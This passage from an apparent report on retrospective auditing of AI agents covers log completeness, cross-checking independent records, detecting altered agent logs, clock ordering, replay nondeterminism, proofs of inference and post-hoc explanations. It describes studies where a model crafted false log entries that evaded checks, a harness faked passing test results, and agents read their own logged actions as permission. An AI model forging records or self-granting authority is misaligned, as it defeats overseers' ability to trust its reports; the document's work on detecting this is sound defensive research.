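3. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and checkpoints, because leaving out c changes nothing in the entries for a and b.
4. A rule that reads only this log must give the same answer in both worlds.
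5. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with payment c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it.
6. A sound rule must therefore answer "undecidable".

The same reasoning underlies He and Yu's limit on what a gate can decide. Zhao extends it to approvals. If a policy requires a person to approve the amount and the recipient, no sound rule can return "supported" when only the audited party recorded the approval, or when the independent record of it omits the amount.

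A claim of compliance is much easier to refute than to support. If the bank's records show that the agent made a payment, and a complete, independent log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false, no matter how many other records are missing. The log has to be complete because otherwise the grant may be among the missing entries. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any payment made without a grant. A thousand correctly approved payments are not enough if another could have gone out unrecorded.

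The proofs are short, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. Zhao assumes that independent record-keepers are accurate and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Assuming that nothing is invented is reasonable for violations, which few people would make up about themselves, but software can also log harmless actions that never took place. The results also give only necessary conditions. For example, a bank's record would not be enough to support the claim if the agent could pay through a second bank.

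Numbering can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate components that monitor an agent's channels, such as its tool calls and its messages to other agents, and number everything that passes. If the record skips from 16 to 18, an entry is missing. This works only on monitored channels, and an agent that numbers its own entries can leave out an event without leaving a gap.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

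An independent record covers the same events but is kept by a party or component that the audited system does not control. Suppose all the agent's refunds have to go through a payment gateway that another team runs. The auditor compares the agent's log with the gateway's for one day.

| Refund | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 euros | 4,000 euros | The records agree |
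| B | No entry | 900 euros | The agent's log omits a payment, or someone else used the agent's account |
| C | 250 euros | No entry | The payment never happened, or it took another route |
| D | 60 euros | 600 euros | One log is wrong, or the amount changed on the way |

She finds refund B by looking for each gateway entry in the agent's log, and refund C by looking for each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log. If she compared in only one direction, she would miss one of them. Zhao takes this approach from financial auditing, where auditors check separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded. Salas only needed to look for the outside journal's entries in the ledger, because nobody had added false entries to the ledger.

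Refund A, the 10:05 payment, matches exactly in the two logs even though it was made without authority, because neither log records approvals. Differences between the logs also need interpreting, because a payment made just before midnight can appear under different dates. Refund C, for example, might be in the gateway's log for the next day.

The services that receive an agent's requests could also keep the independent record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), they issue signed receipts, which the agent's owner can look up. But if there are no receipts, the owner cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that do not issue them. The party that stores the receipts could also withhold some.

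Racioppi relies instead on complete mediation, in which the outside tools accept connections only from one proxy, so the proxy's log should contain every call. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator who controls the proxy could drop an entry before the next checkpoint, so the claim in the same work that an auditor could verify completeness without trusting the operator goes too far. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements of how complete the log is.

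### Can a careful reader notice a false record?

An auditor who has no independent record might try to spot a false log by reading it closely. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models do this. They studied logs written by harnesses, the programs that both run an agent's tools and record what happened.

They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 kept nothing meant for outsiders to check. A language model made these judgements. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the frameworks and rated the other slightly more favourably.

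The team then ran 14 programming tasks twice in each of five harnesses, for 140 runs in total. Three language models read the records and named the fault that the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. The records helped, but the models overestimated how well the records supported their answers. The share of evidence that they classed as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check.

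For the main test, the team made altered copies of 115 records, each with one item removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell the altered copies from the originals side by side. Readers then judged the originals and the copies separately. Three people read each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
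|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini catches the most altered records, but it also raises many false alarms. If an auditor gave it 1,000 records of which 100 were altered, it would flag 463 at these rates, and only 85 of those would be altered. Claude would flag 94, of which 49 would be altered. Claude's warnings are more useful, but it would miss about half of the altered records. These rates are for careful alterations, and clumsy ones would probably be easier to spot.

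A record can have gaps that nobody intended. The harness SWE-agent, running exactly as released, lost tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model's reply contained several calls, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would mislead a reader, and almost all of those came from SWE-agent.

### What a second ledger changed

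The team found the lost calls because it kept a second ledger outside the harness. This ledger recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started, and the files that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions.

Zhao cites an earlier version of the study, in which an outside log exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications the team had planted, while the harness's own hash chain exposed none. The current version reports the same result, but the team treats this as the easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. In harder tests, the program read one unfamiliar record at a time.

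| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted omissions and fabrications | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exceptions added later |
| Runs with a third company's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The result for the 84 clean records is the most convincing, because the team could not adjust the rules after seeing those records. The false-alarm rate for the new records in five formats is less certain, because the lower figure depends on exceptions that the team wrote after reading them. The zero in the last row covers text that the harness invented or changed. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 records, correctly, because SWE-agent had lost calls from them.

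Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Across two rounds of 50 attempts each, 35 attempts passed the original rules. A stricter version, which the team finalized after the first round, rejected all 50 attempts in the second. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness might also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the team had a program change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's record. The ledger of messages then contained the same false results as the record. But the ledger of processes included the result that each test process had returned, so it revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. It raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering.

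Whoever runs the second ledger could rewrite it too, so for the runs with the third company's model, the team obtained that company's copies of all 708 model calls. The copies matched the ledger exactly. A reviewer who can get such copies does not have to trust the operator about the model's inputs and outputs.

Giving readers the ledger along with the record hardly changed how often they named the fault, and the team did not ask them to use it to look for alterations. The evidence therefore supports mechanical comparison more than giving readers more to read. All the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and none of the tests concerned permission. If the refund agent wrote "the manager has approved this" and both ledgers contained the sentence, the auditor would know that the agent wrote it but not whether the manager had approved anything.

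### How large can the clock error be?

Even two complete and honest logs may not establish which event came first. Suppose the approval service recorded the withdrawal at 10:04:00 and the payment service recorded the payment at 10:05:00. Adams and colleagues give a rule for comparing timestamps that also works for these two clocks. The order is certain only if the gap between the times is larger than the sum of the possible errors:

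t(payment) − t(withdrawal) > ε(approval clock) + ε(payment clock)

The two recorded times are 60 seconds apart. If each clock may be wrong by up to 20 seconds, the combined error is at most 40 seconds, so the withdrawal came first. If each may be wrong by up to 30 seconds, both events could have happened at 10:04:30, and the order is no longer certain. IETF's *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better for timestamps. If one service's clock were that accurate, the order would be certain as long as the other's was wrong by less than 59 seconds.

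A smaller clock error can make the order of events uncertain if the services log only hours and minutes. A withdrawal at 10:04:59 and a payment at 10:05:00 would be logged as 10:04 and 10:05, although they were a second apart. Clocks that are wrong by more than a second could then make their order uncertain.

The auditor may be able to bound the difference between the two services' clocks from the messages they exchanged. Suppose the approval service sent the approval at 10:00:00 by its own clock, and the payment service received it at 10:00:02 by its clock. Since a message cannot arrive before it is sent, the payment clock was at most two seconds ahead. The payment service then sent a confirmation at 10:00:03 by its clock, which arrived at 10:00:06 by the approval clock, so the payment clock was at most three seconds behind. If the difference between the clocks stayed about the same for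 the next five minutes, the payment went out between 58 and 63 seconds after the withdrawal.

A trusted timestamp gives only the latest time at which a record could have been made, so it may not show whether a payment came before or after approval was withdrawn. A payment record stamped 10:05 could describe a payment made at 10:03, before the withdrawal. To settle the order, the payment service could copy the latest hash from the approval log into each record it writes. A record containing the hash of the withdrawal entry must have been written after the withdrawal.

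*AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, orders events with a logical clock, which counts events instead of measuring time. In the usual version, each service adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the count to its messages. The recipient moves its own counter past the number it receives, so a message always has a lower count when sent than when it arrives. This reliably orders events that messages connect. But the payment service paid because it had not heard about the withdrawal, so no message connected the two events, and the counters could not establish which came first. If no other evidence establishes the order, the auditor has to call the payment undecidable.

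### When agents read their own logs as permission

An agent may also use its own log later to decide what it is allowed to do. Many agents have a memory that a language model updates from recent events, and this memory can include who has permission for what. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests what happens when the agent's logged decisions go into these updates.

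The researchers invented procurement, cybersecurity and finance cases in which one model updated the memory and another used it to decide on requests. After each request, they added a line to the history with the agent's decision. In a control group, they added neutral notices instead. The models that updated the memory created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control group. In nearly all the failures that came from these lines, the model mistook an order, a refusal or a referral to someone else for permission.

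The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but after three rounds the agents carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer of the permitted requests than agents in the control group. Cerruti and colleagues could not determine which lines had caused the loss of genuine permissions.

The same mistake could mislead an auditor. Suppose the refund agent logs "4,000 euros paid to customer" and its memory later contains "customer approved for refunds up to 4,000 euros". When the agent makes the next refund, the permission appears to be on file, and a hash chain would show no tampering. The auditor has to look for the original grant of permission, and here she would find only the agent's own earlier payment.

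Cerruti and colleagues tried a similar check as an automatic filter, which kept a permission record only if everyone it cited had the power to grant permission. With the filter, agents carried out 7.3% of the requests they should have refused, down from 23.5%. But they also carried out only 53.2% of the permitted requests, down from 93.1%, because the filter deleted genuine permissions that cited a colleague without that power. An auditor can look up the original grant before rejecting such a record.

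## Can the decision be replayed, or the system asked why it acted?

The auditor has the original approval, its withdrawal and two matching logs, but she might still want to watch the agent make the decision again or ask it why it paid. "Replay" can mean three different procedures, and each needs different materials.

| Procedure | What the organisation must have kept | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
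| Reading back the recorded output | The output and the record around it | Nothing new, because no software runs |
| Running the rule again on stored inputs | The exact policy version, every input (including dates and reference tables) and any random seed | The rule gives this result for these inputs |
| Running the model again | The model's weights and number formats, the whole prompt with its hidden parts, the replies from tools, the sampling settings and seed, and the serving software and hardware | The model can produce this output from this context |

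Recomputing a Robodebt demand is an example of the second procedure. It works only if every input to the program was stored. A program that reads the current date, for instance, may give a different result next year.

An agent's actions also depend on the data its tools return. If the retailer reruns the refund agent in November and lets it query the approval service, the agent will find the withdrawal and probably refuse to pay. If the retailer gives it the stored response from 10:00 instead, it will probably pay again. Neither run shows whether an approval was in force at 10:05. The retailer has to disconnect the payment tool before either run, or the replay may send the customer another 4,000 euros.

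### Why the same question can get a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but with hosted models it often doesn't.

Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits but add far more numbers, so the order can still change a token's score slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one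 the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

The order of addition changes because a server handles several customers' requests as a batch and splits up its sums according to the size of the batch. The refund agent's answer at 10:05 can therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the common explanation, that the processor's cores finish in a random order, is mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

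The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A rerun that differs from the log is weak evidence that somebody forged the log. Many reruns can still show how the agent usually responds to the same file. If it pays in 990 of 1,000 runs, payment was its normal response, but if it pays in 500, it was about equally likely to pay or not. The auditor should insist on seeing every run, because otherwise the retailer could repeat the test until it got the answer it wanted.

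### What repeatable answers cost

Published measurements of how much repeatable output slows a model vary widely. To generate 1,000 short answers, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with its first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the order of addition in this way cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Its alternative, which processes each new prompt alone and pads later batches to one fixed size, took 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, compared with 19.4 for standard software and 88.4 for the earlier method. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency, on one generation of processors with a fixed set of software.

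Making one customer's answer repeatable can also slow the server for other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server's throughput fell by 56% when one of the 11 requests it was handling needed a repeatable answer. An organisation that wants repeatability has to accept the slowdown when each decision is made, although reviewers will look at only a few of those decisions.

A product's "deterministic" setting may also fail to guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and starting random state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every comparison with the model Llama3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma3-4B.

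In a test resembling what a reviewer might do, the team let a model write an answer, fed that answer back in as a prompt and compared the scores. With Gemma, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in only 5 of 384 cases in one configuration and 192 in another. A difference in the last bit of a score often changes no word, so the text would differ less often than the scores. The team's own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but ran more slowly than the standard modes.

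Qin and colleagues point out that determinism does not imply correctness. A deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time. CoRun's guarantee also no longer holds if the hardware, the number format or the low-level software changes. If a dispute began seven years after the decision, an organisation could rerun the decision only approximately unless it had kept the old machine working.

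### Proving a result without showing the rule

The person affected usually can't rerun the decision, because the organisation keeps the rule secret. Sometimes it has a good reason. For example, a tax office that published how it selects returns for audit would help people evade tax.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way to check such decisions for procedural regularity. This means that the organisation applied the same rule to everyone, fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect, can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and had no control over any random element. The method uses a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, which hides its contents and prevents the sender from changing them later.

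Suppose a benefits agency selects claims for an extra check. Its secret rule R gives two points for each late report and three for each change of address, and selects anyone with at least seven points. On 1 March the agency publishes A, a hash of the rule joined to a random key k that stops outsiders from guessing the rule. In June the agency selects a woman with two late reports and one change of address, who has 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points. It publishes B, a hash of her data x joined to another key m, along with the result y. It then proves this statement:

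The agency knows R, k, x and m such that H(R ‖ k) = A, H(x ‖ m) = B and R(x) = y.

The agency can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The agency first turns the calculation into equations, such as u = 2a, v = 3b and s = u + v, with further equations for the threshold and the hashes. The proof system then uses random challenges to test whether the agency holds values that satisfy all the equations, and an agency without such values would almost certainly fail. The woman can also ask for m and confirm that B contains her true data.

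Suppose an official wants to select a man with two changes of address, who has only six points. The official would need a threshold of six, but a rule with that threshold would not match A, so the agency could not produce a valid proof.

The proof doesn't show that the rule is lawful, so it would have confirmed any Robodebt demand calculated according to the rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that software can match its specification even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy. The proof also doesn't show that the data are true or that anybody had the power to adopt the rule. In the refund case, the retailer could prove that its software had followed the refund rule, using the approval as it stood at 10:00. The proof would reveal the missing authority only if the inputs had to include the approval's status at 10:05, signed by the approval service.

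The United States grants about 50,000 visas a year through a lottery. Kroll and colleagues found that its software seemed to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. They propose that the software compute all its random values from one recorded number, the seed. But if officials alone chose the seed, they could try thousands of seeds until a favoured applicant won. The seed should therefore combine a number the officials have committed to beforehand with numbers they do not control, such as those from a public draw. Even then, it is hard to prove that officials have not added invented applicants to a secret list.

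### Proofs for language models

In principle, a provider could commit to a language model in the same way and prove that it produced a particular answer. The proof is slow to produce because it has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists reported proving times. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. For GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, the fastest system listed took about 0.3 seconds per generated token on a server without graphics processors. A vendor claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but only in a blog post without peer review. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less.

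Faster methods check less of the computation. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an established system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's own protocol opens only the values along a path through the network. It commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks the opened part in 12.4 milliseconds.

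In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that most full proofs concern a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while the version that serves customers rounds differently. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions may choose different ones, and an honest provider then cannot prove its own answer. Song's design instead checks random samples of the real computation and tolerates normal rounding.

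But at the design's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words in an answer, and still pass. Lowering that limit from one half to one tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce the proof. A prototype of a faster version took 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet shown that this version keeps the hidden data secret. The design also does not prevent a provider from trying several random values of its own and keeping the answer it prefers.

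*DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical alternative in which a checker reruns the model with the same seed and allows for small differences. The basic method needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and checks them only as a batch. A refund decision may be a few hundred tokens long, so the auditor could learn that the provider generally ran the right model, but not that it did so for the decision at 10:05. A more sensitive version that uses the model's internal values can detect some deviations from a single token. Song notes that such checks require the weights and the full context, which customers of a closed model do not have. Trusted hardware, in which a chip certifies the software it runs, is faster than any proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

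These methods would show whether the provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' reports. If the approval service had wrongly reported to the agent that the approval was still in force, the proof would be valid but the payment would still lack authority.

### How an explanation can fit and still be false

When a model is too complex to read, organisations often use a second program to explain its results. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) examines two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a simple linear model that also refuses him, and the bank takes its explanation from that model, perhaps that he would have got the loan with a higher income. LIME would build a different linear model for another applicant, because a linear model can match the bank's model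 closely near one applicant but not everywhere.

SHAP is based on a method for sharing costs. Suppose a taxi costs 10 dollars if Alice rides alone, 15 if Bob rides alone, and 20 if they ride together. Alice adds 10 dollars if she is counted first and 5 if she is counted second, so her share is the average, 7.50, and Bob's is 12.50. SHAP divides a model's result among its inputs in a similar way. The shares it calculates for a loan decision need not correspond to any step inside the bank's model.

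Babic and colleagues call such accounts rationalisations. The problem is that many different rules give the same result in one case. Suppose the bank's model refuses nearly everyone from Steve's postcode, but the bank leaves postcodes out of the simple model it uses for explanations. The bank can then tell him that his income of 28,000 euros was too low, and the employee who signs the letter may believe it. A reviewer with the original model can test the claim by changing one input at a time.

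| File | Income | Postcode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 28,000 | Steve's | Refused |
| Higher income | 35,000 | Steve's | Refused |
| Different postcode | 28,000 | Another | Approved |

These results contradict the bank's letter. Sometimes two inputs matter only in combination, so the reviewer should also change several together. Being able to run this test is a good reason to preserve old models, even if their wording varies from run to run. If the bank has already replaced the model, the reviewer can look for applicants from other postcodes whom it approved on lower incomes, or for design documents that list postcode among the inputs. An explanation first written down after Steve's complaint deserves more suspicion than one in the file from the day of the refusal.

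### Asking the agent

When someone asks a language model why it acted, the model generates a new piece of text from the transcript and the question. The answer is usually fluent, but a newer model that had no part in the payment could read the same transcript and explain the payment just as fluently.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before it paid is better evidence, because the agent's next steps could depend on it. But the model may not mention everything in its context that affected the result. The reviewer can test for omissions much as she would test the bank's letter. Suppose the customer's email included the line "your manager confirmed this by phone". The reviewer runs the stored case 100 times with the line and 100 times without it, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance. If the agent pays in 90 runs with the line and 20 without it, the line accounts for about 70 payments.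 If the written reasoning mentions the phone call in only 30 of the 90, it left out the line in at least about 40 of the payments that depended on it.

The reviewer often won't have the original reasoning. Song lists hidden reasoning among what providers of closed models need to protect. Song also treats the summaries customers may see as the work of a separate model, which the proof does not cover. A summary can leave out the phone call even if the original reasoning mentioned it.

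### Does the real reason matter?

Babic and colleagues think reviewers should worry less about explanation and more about justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he thinks he has. That explains his act but does not justify exposing other patients to the risk. They argue that explanation programs are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot, whereas people can give normative reasons without examining the model's inner workings.

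Their main analogy is an appeal court, where the judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated her. Likewise, a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why his place is fair, given his need, his chances and the needs of others. Understanding the system would not be enough, because patients who fully understood a list that put owners of red sports cars at a disadvantage would trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

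This is persuasive about whether a decision was good, but it does not settle whether the decision was legitimate when it was committed. A strong justification for the refund, such as the retailer owing the money, would not restore the manager's approval. Some rules also make a decision's validity depend on its actual basis. A public body has to consider what is relevant and nothing else, so a reviewer needs to know whether Steve's postcode counted, even if there was a good case for refusing him on income. Courts restrict the new reasons a public body can add later. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, but that exception is larger than they suggest, because a prohibited input can also invalidate a decision without any corruption.

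Reviewers still need evidence of what a system acted on, and recorded reasoning can provide some if other records support it. Suppose the refund agent wrote at 10:04, "The approval from 10:00 is on file, so no further check is needed." If the approval service's own log shows no query from the agent after 10:00, the two records together are good evidence that the agent never checked again. If the agent had instead written "I have just confirmed the approval", the same log would show that this was false. Dai and colleagues found that language models tend to overestimate how much of a record is supported by anything besides the agent's own words, so the auditor should mark which of her findings have a second source.

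She can also use the reasoning to decide where to look. If it mentions a phone call from the manager, she can check the phone records and ask the manager. If the call took place, she has found a possible second approval that was in neither log.

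## How is a retrospective review carried out, step by step?

The auditor of the 10:05 refund now has an approval, its withdrawal, two logs and perhaps a phone call in which the manager gave permission again. The order in which she works can affect her result. If she reads the agent's reasoning before deciding what counts as an approval, she may settle on a definition that happens to fit it. If she asks for the logs a month late, some of them may be gone. Practice in auditing and incident analysis suggests this order:

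1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Fix the claim and the decision rule before reading the records.
3. Establish the timeline.
4. Recover the rule and the authority in force at commit.
5. Apply the five tests to the action.
6. Look for evidence against the provisional result.
7. State the verdict and its limits.
8. Assign responsibility, as a separate question.

The steps overlap a little. For example, she names a policy version in step 2 but doesn't confirm that it was in force until step 4. If it wasn't, she should correct the claim openly and keep the original wording on file.

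### Preserving the evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides what an investigator needs into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The logs should cover every component, because the fault may lie in the software around the model, such as a filter or the code that reads the tools' output. The tool information includes the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the refund, that means the status of the approval at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:05.

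Some of the records a reviewer needs are soon deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored no data by default. An auditor who samples a payment six weeks after it was made may find that only the retailer still has a copy of what the model received.

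The reviewer should first ask the retailer, the bank and the model's provider to suspend routine deletion for the period under review. She should also copy the agent's memory before anyone questions the agent, because a new conversation may change it. If she leaves a hash of her copies with someone else, she can show later that she did not alter them.

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

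Suppose the auditor reads the logs first, and the retailer then tells her that its rule only ever required an approval at the time the agent started work. She can't easily tell whether that was the rule or an interpretation the retailer adopted after it saw the withdrawal. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts, helps here by forbidding professional auditors to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification. Even after a justified change, they may not disregard evidence they already obtained.

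Zhao applies this discipline to AI agents. A claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. For claims that every action in scope met a stated policy, Zhao's decision rule allows three verdicts:

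- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists in something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

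### An email agent in five states of evidence

Zhao works through the method using the example of a firm whose agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its more precise policy, P-7 version 3, requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. Grants that the agent obtains for itself do not count.

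The auditable claim is that every email the agent sent to an external address with an attachment in March 2026 met this version of P-7. Three logs are relevant to this claim.

| Log | Writer | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | What the agent recorded doing, and which grant it named |
| Grant log | The authorization server, which issues permissions | Who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
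| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | What went out, to whom, and with which attachment |

The five states differ in what evidence the auditor has.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and permits email to any domain | March claim undecidable | A configuration contains no record of emails |
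| B | For email tx-19, all three logs match, and the grant log contains a person's earlier approval | This email met P-7 | Three separate writers recorded matching facts |
| C | For email tx-23, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not a grant |
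| D | For email tx-31, the agent log names no grant and lacks the identifier that links the logs, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log when it moved its storage | This email is undecidable | The grant may have existed |
| E | The signed agent log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account, and no grant matches the fourth | The fourth email is undecidable | Someone else may have used the account |

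A reviewer can use the configuration in State A to answer a different question, whether the agent's permissions were too broad. The agent could email any domain, which was far more access than it needed for a task involving only one outside lawyer.

In State B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. These times alone establish that the approval came first only if the combined error of the two clocks is less than four seconds. The March claim is also unresolved, because the auditor still has to match every other delivery with a grant.

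State C shows why the wording has to be settled first. Someone using the account of a user named Alvarez confirmed the email in the chat window, which might well count as a person's approval under the firm's original statement. But P-7 requires a grant, and this was recorded in the worksheet before anyone read the logs, so the firm cannot go back to the looser meaning. The verdict does not settle what Alvarez understood or intended.

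State C also depends on when the gap in State D occurred. Under P-7, a person may approve a grant some time before the agent uses it. If the lost hour came before tx-23 went out on 6 March, the missing grant could have been approved during that hour, and the auditor could no longer say that tx-23 violated the policy. The numbering of the emails suggests that the gap came later.

In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it does not log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. If a person sent it, the claim does not cover it. A gateway that recorded which program connected to it could settle whether the agent or a person sent the email.

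None of the five states leads to "supported". The completeness proofs imply that this verdict is much harder to reach than "contradicted". The records were also made up for teaching, and no agent produced them. Zhao acknowledges that nobody on the team has tested the method. To test it, testers would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign what was left. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of violation, and time each check. Until someone does this, the case is good evidence that the definitions fit together, but not that auditors who use them make fewer mistakes.

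### From the timeline to the verdict

For each entry in the refund's timeline, the auditor notes who wrote it, which clock supplied the time and how wrong that clock could be. The timeline also includes events after 10:05, but the five tests concern the moment of commit.

Zhao's verdicts concern only a stated policy, but a stated policy can itself be invalid, as Robodebt's formula was. For step 4, the auditor therefore needs the text of the refund rule as it stood at 10:05, along with evidence of who adopted the rule and who gave the manager the power to approve refunds. She should then apply all five tests even if one fails, because a payment that lacked approval may also have gone to the wrong account, and the retailer would have to repair that differently.

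Her provisional result is that the payment lacked authority. Evidence that could overturn it includes the phone call, a slow clock in the approval service, and a term in the retailer's rules that lets payments go out for a few seconds after a withdrawal. If she had provisionally found the payment legitimate, she would have searched for withdrawals and for earlier attempts that a check had blocked. The IAASB standard requires auditors to consider both corroborating and contradicting evidence, and to document how they dealt with anything inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter. The Indian auditing standards in Studycafe's *Conforming Amendments to Other Standards arising from SA 315Revised* (2023) also count missing information as evidence in some cases, such as when managers refuse to sign a statement the auditor requested.

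The wording of the verdict should reflect how much work the reviewer did. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who has obtained reasonable assurance states that the information is correct in all material respects. After a limited engagement, which involves fewer procedures, she can state only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. Readers can easily mistake this for the stronger conclusion, so the standard requires her to state that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

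The auditor assigns responsibility last because whoever took the final action may not have caused the problem. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log contains only the second agent's request. The auditor could conclude from the log that the request broke the policy, but she would blame the wrong party if she stopped at the name recorded there. She also has to find out who started the task and who chose the add-on.

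### What the method takes from assurance standards

Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an auditor must determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can expect to obtain the evidence. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In Zhao's method, the criteria are the policy and its version, the subject is the actions and period, and the evidence is the logs.

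The comparison of logs in both directions draws on ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks of error in financial statements. In an example from the accountancy body ACCA, auditors trace ledger entries back to customers' orders to check that recorded sales occurred, and look for each order in the ledger to check that no sale is missing.

The email case pays too little attention to neutrality. The March claim leaves out emails without attachments, so even a verdict of "supported" would not confirm that a person approves every external email. A firm that drafts its own claim can narrow it until it passes. Auditors can limit this by printing the original public statement next to the claim they tested.

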